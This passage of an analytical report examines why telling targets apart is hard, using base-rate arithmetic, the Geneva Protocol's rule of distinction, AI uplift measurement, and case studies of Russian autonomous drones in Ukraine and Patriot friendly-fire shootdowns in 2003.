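# Why telling targets apart is the hard part, and what that means for the misuse of AI

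## What discrimination means and why it is difficult

In writing about weapons and security, discrimination means affecting the intended targets of an action and sparing everyone and everything else. A soldier with a rifle and a clear view can discriminate well, but a buried mine goes off under a farmer's foot as readily as under a soldier's. Malicious programs also differ in this way, since one may damage a single factory while another damages every machine it can reach. Discrimination also matters to a company that runs a chatbot, which may want to refuse a poisoner but answer a toxicology student who asks much the same question.

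It is usually easier to build a system that harms whatever it meets than one that harms only what its makers mean it to harm. If so, people who do not care whom they hurt can use a new technology before careful people can, because careful people have to wait until it can tell targets apart. Horowitz (2016) described an early stage of this gap, when simple autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action) were already possible, but robots able to tell a person holding a rifle from a person holding a stick still seemed to be "on the horizon".

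The claim also has a competitive version, in which the careless arrive first and put pressure on everyone else to lower their standards. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team behind the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, described it on the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025 by quoting Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense. Work had asked what a military should do if its competitors hand decisions over to machines and "their decisions are bad, but they're faster".

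How much of this is true depends on exactly what people can skip if they don't care whom they hit, and the word "discrimination" is too vague to make that clear.

### Four demands under one word

Discrimination covers at least four separate demands. Identification means picking the target out from everything around it. Containment means keeping the effects from spreading beyond the target after release, including back to whoever released them. User safety means that the people who make, store, carry and launch a weapon survive doing so. Reliability means that the weapon works when and where its user wants it to.

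An actor who does not care who dies has no need to identify targets, but that may be the only requirement they avoid. Even a very callous group usually wants a weapon that won't kill its own members while they are building it. It also wants the weapon to work, because a failed device hurts nobody and may lead the police to the group. Some actors would not care about containment and would welcome any spread, but most have a territory, supporters or families somewhere, and an effect that spreads without limit will eventually reach them.

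Attackers who don't care whom they hit can skip identifying targets, but this advantage is only as large as identification's share of the total difficulty. They save a great deal of work if the machine already flies and explodes reliably and the remaining problem is recognising what is below it, but very little if the hard part is getting the weapon to work at all, because careful attackers face that problem too.

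The demands also overlap. Wood reports in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026) that critics of autonomous weapons complain that the machines cannot recognise the cues that distinguish a civilian or a surrendering soldier, and that some behave too unpredictably for anyone to use them with discrimination. The second complaint is about reliability. A weapon with perfect recognition that then veers off course still hits bystanders, so unreliability matters more to a careful user, who wants to avoid both missed targets and harm to other people, than to a careless user, who minds only the misses.

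### The arithmetic of rare targets

Better cameras and software alone may not solve identification, because targets are usually rare among the things that resemble them. Even a low false-alarm rate can then mean that most of the objects a system flags are not targets.

Suppose that 1,000 vehicles pass along a road and 10 of them are military. A classifier, meaning a program that sorts what it observes into classes, flags 95% of the military vehicles. It also wrongly flags 5% of the others. On average the counts come out like this:

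| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Other | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

The classifier flags about 59 vehicles, and only 9.5 of those, or 16%, are military. Five flags in six point at somebody harmless. Yet the classifier sorts 95% of all the vehicles correctly, so an honest salesman could call it 95% accurate. (A broken one that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate on the same road.)

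The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability that a flagged vehicle really is military:

P(M|F) = P(M) × P(F|M) ÷ ( P(M) × P(F|M) + P(not M) × P(F|not M) )

M stands for "the vehicle is military" and F for "the classifier flags it". The upright bar means "given that".

- P(M|F), on the left, is the share of flags that are right, which is the number a careful user cares about.
- P(M) is the base rate, the share of real targets among everything the system looks at: here 0.01.
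- P(F|M) is the detection rate, 0.95.
- P(not M) is the share of vehicles that are not military, 0.99.
- P(F|not M) is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless vehicles that the classifier flags anyway: 0.05.

With these numbers the top line is 0.0095 and the bottom line is 0.0095 plus 0.0495, which gives 0.16.

The false-positive rate affects the share of correct flags far more than the detection rate does, because it applies to the 990 harmless vehicles and the detection rate applies to only 10. Raising the detection rate to 100% increases the share of correct flags only from 16% to 17%. For 95% of flags to be correct, the number of false flags has to fall from 49.5 to 0.5. That requires a false-positive rate of about 0.05%, or one mistake in nearly 2,000 harmless vehicles, which is a hundredfold improvement on a classifier that already looked good.

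Showing that the improvement is real also takes work. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.05%, a tester needs to run about 6,000 harmless vehicles past the system without it flagging any. Those vehicles also have to resemble the ones the system will meet later, which is hard to guarantee in war because the other side paints, hides and borrows vehicles.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applied the same calculation in 2000 to software that watches computers for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small site whose machines write a million log records a day, of which 20 come from two break-ins. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be genuine. Axelsson presented these numbers as assumptions, but the conclusion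 holds even if they change considerably, because harmless records so heavily outnumber the others. Axelsson also drew on studies of people who run power stations and paper mills, and concluded that most operators will have lost all faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. A high false-alarm rate therefore makes operators likely to disregard the true alarms too.

False alarms can also be reduced without a better classifier. One way is to search where targets are common. If 500 of the 1,000 vehicles are military, 95% of the original classifier's flags are correct. Another is to gather more evidence before acting. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles to the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov. As Scharre told the story to 80,000 Hours, Petrov knew that the system was new and probably untrustworthy, and thought that a real American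 attack would involve far more than five missiles. He telephoned the ground radar stations, which had detected nothing, and reported a malfunction. In the formula's terms, Petrov started from a very low base rate and then sought a second, independent test. But searching only where targets are common leaves other areas unsearched, and a second test takes time, which Petrov barely had.

An actor indifferent to errors needs none of this. If such an actor wants to destroy the ten military vehicles and does not mind what happens to the rest, the 5% classifier is good enough. It cuts the number of strikes per military vehicle from 100, with no classifier, to about six. Someone who does not care about bystanders may still care about wasted ammunition, and if strikes are expensive, even a ruthless user has some reason to want better accuracy. Cheap weapons weaken that incentive. An actor who counts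 every vehicle on the road as a target does not need a classifier, because the base rate is 100%.

### The legal rule

The law of war demands discrimination from everyone, but in practice it constrains only those who obey it. Its central text on the subject is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to "direct their operations only against military objectives". Lawyers call this the principle of distinction. Outside the law, many writers call it "discrimination", although Wood notes that some scholars think the two words name separate legal duties. Usage varies even among specialists. *Indiscriminate attacks*, an entry in the glossary of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the body that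 watches over the Geneva Conventions, uses "without discrimination" where the treaty uses "without distinction".

Article 51 forbids making civilians the object of attack, and forbids violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among them. It also bans three kinds of indiscriminate attack. In the first, the attacker does not direct the attack at a specific military objective. The second uses a weapon or method that nobody can direct at one, and the third uses a weapon or method whose effects nobody can limit as the Protocol requires. The first kind concerns the conduct of an attacker who could aim but does not, the second is a failure of something close to identification, and the third is a failure of containment. These provisions do not deal with the safety of the weapon's user.

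The Article adds two cases that stretch the ordinary sense of "indiscriminate". One is bombarding a town as though several separate military objectives in it were a single one. The other is attacking a military objective when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". According to the ICRC, the three-part definition is also customary law, which arises from the settled practice of states, and it applies in civil wars as well as wars between states. It therefore covers armed groups too.

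A group that picks out a particular village or congregation and murders the people in it has directed an attack at civilians, which Article 51 bans separately from indiscriminate attacks. In the technical sense, such a group discriminates, because it has an intended target and has to find it. Even a cruel actor faces the identification problem unless it is indifferent to whom it hits.

Under Article 50 of the Protocol, those who do obey it must treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. Article 57 requires planners to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The Protocol sets no percentage, so the 95% in the vehicle example is an illustration. Nor does the Protocol require zero errors. It permits attacks that will foreseeably harm civilians, provided that the attacker aims at a military objective, takes precautions, and does not expect excessive harm.

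Wood uses this latitude to argue against the claim. On this view, the law regulates the use of weapons far more than the weapons themselves, so the right question is whether a commander may use a given machine in a given place. In a war between regular armies, much of the fighting aims to destroy equipment, and recognising a tank is a fairly simple task for a machine. Some anti-tank weapons may mistake heavy construction or farm machinery for armour, but Wood sees this as a reason to keep them away from building sites or to weigh the risk, not a reason to call them unlawful. Wood also argues that surrender is less of an obstacle than critics suppose. The Protocol protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", and a machine can learn to recognise raised hands or a white flag. Wood treats civil wars separately because they are harder, with fighters who dress like everyone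 else.

This is a persuasive account of the law, and the arithmetic partly supports it. A commander who sends a mediocre classifier to a stretch of front where nearly every vehicle is military has raised the base rate, and the false flags mostly disappear. But the commander has then done the discriminating, by knowing where the civilians are. Getting that knowledge takes effort, and a careful army still has to get it before using the weapon. Wood's statement that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform has a similar gap. It addresses how well a machine recognises a real uniform, but not how often it would mistake working clothes for one in a crowd of several thousand people. The claim that careless users have an advantage therefore survives in a narrower form. Their advantage ought to be small on a battlefield emptied of civilians and large in a city.

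### Uplift, and the means an actor already has

A head start matters only if the technology is useful to whoever has it. AI safety researchers usually call this usefulness uplift, meaning how much a tool adds to what an actor could do without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an uplift study as a comparison between people who do a task with an AI system and people who do it from a relevant baseline, such as the internet without AI.

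How much a chatbot appears to help depends on the baseline. Suppose that 2 of 100 people succeed at a technical task from memory, 20 of 100 succeed with textbooks and a search engine, and 24 of 100 succeed with textbooks, a search engine and a chatbot. Comparing the chatbot group with the memory group shows a twelvefold improvement, but most of it comes from the textbooks and search engine. The chatbot's release added four successes per 100 people. The report by Bengio and colleagues uses a related term, marginal risk, for the extra risk that a release creates beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

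Researchers disagree about how to use the word "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support, and because two research communities mean different things by it. AI safety researchers usually use it with concern about who gains the ability, while researchers who study human performance use it to mean only a measured rise in output. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish three scores, for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together, along with their ratios and margins of error. The score for the AI alone is relevant to misuse because, if the AI does as well without the human as with one, the user's skill matters little and lack of skill no longer holds anyone back.

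This measure raises a difficulty for the claim about careless actors. People who are content to hurt anyone have long had cheap ways to do so, such as landmines and unguided rockets, so their baseline is high. A new technology may well become usable for them years before it is usable for a careful army, and still add little to the harm they could already do. The careful army may start with no good way to strike one vehicle in a crowded street, and so gain more from the same technology once it works. A case in which careless actors use a technology first therefore doesn't necessarily show that they gain much from it.

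Gains to attackers also have to be weighed against gains to defenders. The offense–defense balance compares the resources needed to carry out an attack with those needed to defend against it. A shift toward the defender makes attacks take more resources or do less damage, and a shift toward the attacker does the opposite.

### Seven cases

Seven cases from war, terrorism, computer attack and AI safeguards put these distinctions to work, and each answers a different question.

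Scharre told 80,000 Hours that people still steer most of the drones in Ukraine by remote control. Comparing Russia's V2U drone with Ukraine's reliance on human pilots tests whether an army that tolerates more mistakes hands target selection to machines sooner. The American Patriot air-defence system, which fired on friendly forces in 2003, can show how much identification constrains a defender, who has to stop hostile missiles without firing on friendly aircraft. The drones of the Islamic State, the jihadist group that held much of Iraq and Syria in the mid-2010s, help show whether armed groups choose weapons because they can use them carelessly or for ordinary reasons such as price and dependability.

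Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway with poison gas in 1995, did not much care which passengers it killed. Its case is therefore a way to examine how much work user safety and reliability take when an attacker does not need to identify targets, and whether AI would reduce that work. Two malicious programs illustrate the problem of containment: Stuxnet, which damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear site, and NotPetya, which began in Ukraine in 2017 and spread to companies across the world. Comparing them gives some idea of how much extra work it takes to keep an attack on its target, and whether AI changes the amount. Boko Haram, a jihadist group in north-eastern Nigeria whose members have used chatbots, does choose its victims, so its case raises the questions of how much work choosing takes and whether AI can reduce it. A US audit of four chatbots presents another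 form of the vehicle problem, with the AI developer in the position of the careful user. The question there is whether a safeguard can pick out the few people who mean harm from the very many who ask similar questions for harmless reasons.

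## Russia's V2U drone and the human pilots Ukraine still uses

The V2U is a small Russian attack drone. Ukrainian specialists who have examined captured ones believe that it finds and chooses its own targets. On both sides of the war, people usually make that choice. Russia has reportedly kept using the V2U despite civilian casualties, so it looks like a good example of a careless user adopting autonomous targeting before more careful ones do, though the evidence for the drone's autonomy is uneven and Ukraine has been testing similar weapons.

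### What investigators found in captured drones

The fullest public account is *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. CSIS drew on Russian documents, Russian Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, and concluded that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat.

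The strongest evidence that V2Us can fly without a human pilot comes from the ones Ukraine intercepted in October and November 2025. They had no modem or other means of outside communication, so nobody could steer them or call them back after launch. Those intercepted in June and July had mobile-network modems, so an operator could probably have stayed in touch with them.

That doesn't prove that the drone chooses its targets, since it might be flying to a place someone picked beforehand. Navigating by camera is weak evidence too. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russia's long-range autonomous weapons, notes that Tomahawk cruise missiles already matched the ground below them against stored pictures in the 1980s. The case for target selection therefore depends on the V2U's software and behaviour. CSIS reports that the drone has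 enough computing power to select targets and, apparently, a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) that picks out vehicles, infrastructure and human activity. According to CSIS, the network relies on contrast, shape and movement, not on what the object is. Such a program could presumably find a lorry, but there is little reason to think it could tell a military lorry from a civilian one.

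The V2U's behaviour is harder to check. CSIS reports that in May 2025 seven V2Us left their planned mission after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes what seems to be the same model without naming it. A Ukrainian radio-warfare specialist saw six of the drones together on 18 May, with wings of different colours. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day, in groups of two to six, and no operator had to approve the final strike. CSIS suspects that the colours help the drones recognise each other and fly as a group, but calls this an inference.

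The May attack is weaker evidence than it first seems. It came before the captures of June and July, at a time when V2Us still had modems, so somebody may have redirected the seven drones. CSIS also doesn't say where the attack happened. It writes in its summary that Russia has kept developing the drone "despite resulting civilian casualties", but in its case study of the V2U it doesn't give the number of people killed or injured, in this attack or any other.

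Later V2Us therefore almost certainly flew without anyone controlling them, and they likely chose targets. It is plausible that they have hurt civilians, but CSIS does not give the details an outsider would need to check.

### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

A better documented attack involved a different drone, the Molniya. Volunteers first built this cheap Russian model in workshops, and it later went into mass production with state money. On 6 July 2026, a Molniya exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men.

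Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian investigators think nobody was flying the drone. It had a camera but no antenna, and it flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Its computer was unencrypted, so specialists could read the terrain images and the code, which they say listed the kinds of object the drone was trained to attack. They believe an operator sent it towards the petrol station and left it to pick out a fuel tank there.

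This evidence about target selection is stronger than what has been published about the V2U, because the investigators say they read a list of target types and did not have to guess from the drone's behaviour. It still comes almost entirely from one side in the war. The reporters photographed the computers inside two other drones, but the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed three people.

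Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system causing civilian deaths, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Her statement is somewhat hard to reconcile with what CSIS had written earlier about the V2U. Both can be true if the V2U's victims survived or if nobody documented their deaths, but the earlier wording deserves some caution.

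According to The Insider, the drone that killed these people failed to get round a building near the petrol station and blew up there. Other drones in the attack did not explode. This was mainly a failure of reliability. The drone had not mistaken the people for soldiers, so better recognition would not have prevented their deaths. But somebody had decided to test an experimental weapon over a city, where a miss could easily hit a passer-by.

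### How pilots and software share the work

Most attack drones in Ukraine instead rely on a pilot, who watches live video from the drone, finds something to attack and marks it. The software stores an image of the target and steers towards it, even if the target moves or the pilot loses the signal. Engineers call this machine vision, and both armies have been developing it since at least mid-2023. Ukraine wanted it mainly because Russian jamming, radio interference that cuts the link between pilot and drone, was making drones miss. The Institute for the Study of War stresses that these drones cannot distinguish targets independently.

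Russia mostly works this way too. In August 2026 Meduza reported that both armies had so far used machine vision at scale only for the last part of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target. The V2U and the drones over Zaporizhzhia are exceptions.

Ukraine has also tested autonomous drones. In late May 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then its minister for digital transformation, announced that Ukraine had tested in battle a large drone that carries two smaller ones and can find and strike targets autonomously. By the summer of 2026 Ukraine was testing systems that select their own targets in Crimea, according to Fedorov, who had by then served as defence minister. Toggweiler's *Ukraine* describes an earlier "test", two years before the article, in which a Ukrainian unit's autonomous drones killed Russian soldiers and destroyed a lorry. That test took place by about the end of 2024 at the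 latest, several months before the Russian swarms of May 2025.

Even when a person chose the target, the software often failed. The Institute for the Study of War collected examples from 2024 and early 2025. In footage published in January 2024, a Lancet, one of Russia's more expensive attack drones, locked on to an armoured vehicle, then veered away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Other footage showed Lancets hitting artillery and rocket launchers, but none showed them attacking camouflaged targets. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing machine vision for almost two years said in May 2025 that it was still "raw". Machine vision usually worked on fixed-wing drones that fly longer distances, but drones had trouble following moving targets, and the cameras on small piloted drones could not recognise a target 500 metres away. Both armies turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic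 cable, which lets a person steer all the way to the target despite radio jamming.

Most of these were failures to hit the chosen target. Weak guidance and lost target locks would be almost as much of a problem for an army that did not care about civilians as for one that did.

CSIS reports that the Lancet's makers seem to have since retrained its software on more and better pictures, and that it reportedly recognises targets better in bad weather. Some of this account relies on the manufacturer's claims. The company credited Lancets with hits on fast naval drones, for example, but Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one such strike thought a person had probably flown the final approach.

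The growth in numbers is clearer. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War wrote that neither army had used AI drones at scale. By September 2025 Russia was reportedly launching about 2,200 of one Molniya model in a month, and CSIS says that every mass-produced Molniya now has basic homing. Once an operator has chosen a target, this homing follows a moving object that stands out from its background, without classifying it. The main gain by late 2025 was therefore that drones could stay on a target through jamming. If the Ukrainian investigators are right, the drones over Zaporizhzhia in 2026 also recognised a type of object. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN say that Ukrainian intelligence now reports both drones and cruise missiles that search for and choose what to attack.

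### Why recognition is hard in war

Recognising a fuel tank is much easier than recognising an enemy soldier. The tank stays in place and usually isn't disguised, while soldiers move and hide, knowing that the other side's cameras are searching for them.

Camouflage makes a real target look like its surroundings, so the software misses it. Decoys cause the opposite mistake. If a plywood tank looks enough like the tanks in the training pictures, software that works as trained can still waste a weapon on it. The pictures also go out of date as crews add screens and netting to their vehicles and snow changes how a field looks. Kronshtadt, a Russian drone maker, developed a system that keeps retraining recognition software on images from the user's own drones. CSIS describes changing battlefield conditions as one of the central problems the system is meant to solve.

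Telling friend from enemy can be harder than telling a tank from a tractor, because the Russian and Ukrainian armies both use Soviet-designed vehicles and capture them from each other. Sometimes the only difference is a painted mark or which side of the front line the vehicle is on. Telling civilians from combatants often depends on what people are doing, which a single picture may not show. A man loading boxes into a pickup could be supplying a mortar crew or moving house. Away from the front line most people are civilians, so even a small error rate produces many wrong targets.

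Surrender is also difficult because a soldier who gives up becomes protected within seconds, while wearing the same uniform and perhaps standing beside the same rifle. Software has to detect the gesture through a moving camera, early enough to turn the drone away. Machines can learn to recognise raised hands, as Wood says, but they need a clear enough picture. The Ukrainian manufacturer's remark about 500 metres suggests that small drones often don't get one until late in the approach.

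An army that doesn't care about civilians avoids only part of the problem of telling targets apart. It can ignore surrender and doesn't have to spare the man with the pickup, but it still wastes drones on decoys and doesn't want to kill its own troops. An attacker who wants to kill civilians and has no troops nearby avoids nearly all of the problem.

### Choussat's argument

Felix Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, generalises from this difference. On a battlefield, an autonomous weapon has to avoid its own side's troops and equipment, cope with camouflage and decoys, anticipate defences and find the weak points of armoured targets. For now, Choussat writes, only people can do this well enough. Killing unarmed civilians takes much less skill in choosing targets, so Choussat argues that drones will be autonomous enough for indiscriminate use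 before they are autonomous enough for precise use in battle. Choussat quotes Ukraine's Azov brigade as saying that anyone who doesn't care about civilians "can simply hit any target that moves".

This is hard to dispute as a claim about identification, but careless attackers still need a weapon that works. The Zaporizhzhia drone had an easy object to recognise and still could not get past a building. People who want to kill civilians also already have simpler ways to do it.

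The V2U partly supports the argument that careless use requires less ability to tell targets apart. If CSIS is right, the drone's target recognition is crude, well short of what a careful army would need near civilians, and Russia sent it into combat anyway. But Russia is fighting another army, and it had other reasons to want a drone that needs no pilot.

### Tolerance of error, jamming or industry

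Jamming is the most obvious of those reasons. The enemy can't jam a drone's radio link if it doesn't have one, and CSIS treats this as a main purpose of the V2U's design. But Ukraine faces Russian jamming too, so jamming explains why both armies want autonomy better than it explains any difference between them. Both armies can also get around jamming with fibre-optic drones, which keep a pilot in control, but the cable adds weight and shortens flights, so it is less useful for long missions.

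Industrial conditions favour Russia in some ways and Ukraine in others. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Ukraine was short of money, computing power and specialists in 2025, and had to spend much of what it had on immediate needs, including catching up with Russia's fibre-optic drones. The Russian government had reportedly put 243 billion roubles, about $3 billion, into 407 aircraft-production companies between 2023 and 2024. But Ukraine was ahead in data. Its Delta system already pooled information from drones, satellites and ground sensors across the armed forces, which helps in training recognition software, while Russia was still trying to build an equivalent. Hardware was not a great obstacle for Russia. The small computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone is not on sale in Russia, but Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that it is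 available on resale markets.

Some evidence also suggests that Russia tolerates error. CSIS refers to Russia's "demonstrated willingness" to use experimental and partly finished systems in combat, and Ukraine says that Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. An army that gave much weight to civilian lives would have tested them elsewhere. But this shows only that Russia tolerated the risk. CSIS cites no Russian order or official accepting more mistakes in return for earlier use, so that motive remains a guess.

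Tolerance of error seems to explain how widely Russia used autonomous drones better than it explains when Russia first had them. If Toggweiler's report is right, Ukrainian drones had killed soldiers autonomously before the V2U swarms appeared, and Ukraine announced its carrier drone in the same month as those swarms. Russia differs more clearly in how many drones it launched and where. It sent out dozens a day and later tested them over a city, which goes well beyond a trial against soldiers and a lorry.

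Even that is tentative, because Ukrainian investigators publish what they find in Russian wreckage and have little reason to publicise their own side's accidents. Crimea also has civilians, although Meduza knew of no reported deaths from the tests there as of August 2026. Ukraine is also under the kind of pressure Bob Work worried about. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* presents the country's push for battlefield AI as a response to Russia and as a problem of balancing ethics against survival.

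### Can such weapons obey the law?

Many critics think autonomous weapons cannot meet the rule of distinction. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that users of these weapons "likely will not know who or what will be struck".

Wood replies that the law mostly concerns where and how a commander uses such a machine. That does not excuse what happened in Zaporizhzhia. A commander who sends an experimental drone into a city has chosen one of the worst places for it, and the law can prohibit that choice without prohibiting every autonomous weapon. The V2U is a bigger problem for Wood's argument, which works only for machines that stay where commanders send them. If seven drones really did abandon their planned mission because they detected vehicles and civilians elsewhere, the commander's choice of place no longer determined what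 they would attack.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I also requires an attacker to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Nobody can send a cancel order to a drone with no receiver, so the drone's own software would have to detect the mistake. Older weapons such as artillery shells can't be called back either, but a gunner chooses where to fire and the shell lands within seconds or minutes. When a drone searches for its own target, there is much more time for the facts to change.

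### The UN talks in 2026

States discuss these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

In August 2026 the UN and the ICRC renewed their call for a binding agreement. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that they want it to ban autonomous weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and those that deliberately target people. A ban on targeting people would probably cover a V2U that goes after human activity. It might not cover the Zaporizhzhia drone, which killed three people but was apparently aiming for a fuel tank. Opponents of that drone would have to argue that its effects were too unpredictable, and states could disagree for years about where to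 set that limit.

On 5 September nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. At the Convention's review conference in Geneva in November, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year.

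*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how that proposal changed over the last days of the conference. Løvold is critical of the outcome but gives specific changes in wording. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At around 2 a.m. on 21 November, the draft still said that states would "negotiate" this instrument and that it would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both points. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

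The final decision gives a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft a text. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), states will decide only after that whether the text becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law governs autonomous weapons, which is close to Wood's starting point. But someone who agrees that the law applies to a commander who uses a V2U can still want a treaty that specifies how much control the commander must keep.

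Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, defended the result as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC said it regretted the failure to agree on immediate negotiations. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that support a binding agreement or are open to negotiating one. Those states could pursue a treaty elsewhere, and Løvold expects the serious ones to do so. Russia and the United States would not have to join it, however, and either country can still block a binding protocol inside the Convention when the experts finish their work in 2028.

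## Patriot missiles in 2003 and the defender's need to discriminate

Defensive weapons also have to tell targets apart, often in less time than an attacker has and with more friends and bystanders nearby. The US Army's Patriot is an air-defence system that entered service in the early 1980s. Each battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers, and its computer can track an object in the sky, classify it and fire at it with very little human help. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriots twice failed to recognise friendly aircraft, shooting down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 and killing three people.

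The Patriots otherwise did well. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that they had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they guarded, intercepting eight and probably the ninth. According to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, crews did not fire at another six Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land.

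### The Tornado and the F/A-18

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time, when a Patriot radar picked it up. The battery's computer classed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The crew sent the standard identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, an electronic signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

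The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found many contributory causes. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered models from all over the world, and an ordinary descent towards an airfield fitted them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the missiles Iraq was known to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They also lacked a second set of IFF codes that all coalition aircraft used. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms.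 If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

Others in the coalition therefore knew much of what the crew needed to know, including that a pair of Tornados was coming home and by what route.

After this accident, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot on and off for more than 35 years, describes in *Patriot Wars* how that precaution contributed to the next accident. Batteries put their launchers on standby but left the computer in automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. An officer at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready.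 The officer meant only that they should prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires. The interceptor's own seeker found no missile, locked on to an F/A-18 and destroyed it. UPI (2003) reported that the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, had named American Patriots as one of his main worries in his last email home.

The computer misclassified the Tornado, which was a real aircraft. In White's case, the computer reported a target that didn't exist, and an officer misunderstood what his own order would do. Better recognition of aircraft might have saved the Tornado's crew, but saving White would have required a radar that didn't report phantom missiles and a control system whose settings were harder to forget.

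Before the inquiries had finished, the physicist Theodore Postol pointed out to the Los Angeles Times, in *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, that Iraq's air force was grounded, so there was never a reason to fire at an aeroplane. This was a sensible use of the base rate, but it would not have been enough, because the Patriots already had no orders to defend against aircraft, and both times the system had identified the target to its operators as a missile.

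### Rare errors and 41,000 flights

Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the 30 days of the campaign, and the Patriot force had about 60 fire units. The Defense Science Board reckoned that the number of occasions on which a Patriot might have observed a friendly aircraft ran into the millions. If every unit had seen every flight once, for example, there would have been 2.46 million encounters. The chance of at least one mistake is then:

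P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the chance of wrongly firing in a single encounter and n is the number of encounters. Even if p is one in a million, the chance of shooting down at least one friendly aircraft is about 91%. Getting that chance below 5% requires lowering p to about one in 50 million.

These figures only illustrate the scale. Most flights never came near most batteries, and the formula treats each encounter as independent, even though a Tornado with a failed transponder would not have answered any battery that challenged it. But the Board also concluded from its own count that even very unlikely failures could lead to such accidents.

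Patriot wrongly fired on about one in 20,000 friendly flights, which looks like a good record. Its record looks terrible as a share of shots fired. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counted 11 engagements by American units, of which two, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. Both figures are correct, but the second is so high because there were few real targets. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles at the defended areas and the Patriots had made the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 2%.

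Patriot's automatic mode was designed for a different kind of war. According to Hawley, its logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear attack, nearly everything on the radar would have been hostile, and a mistaken shot would have mattered little compared with the attack itself. The Board likewise thought that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for Iraq, where it put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1.

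### What it cost to stop the mistakes

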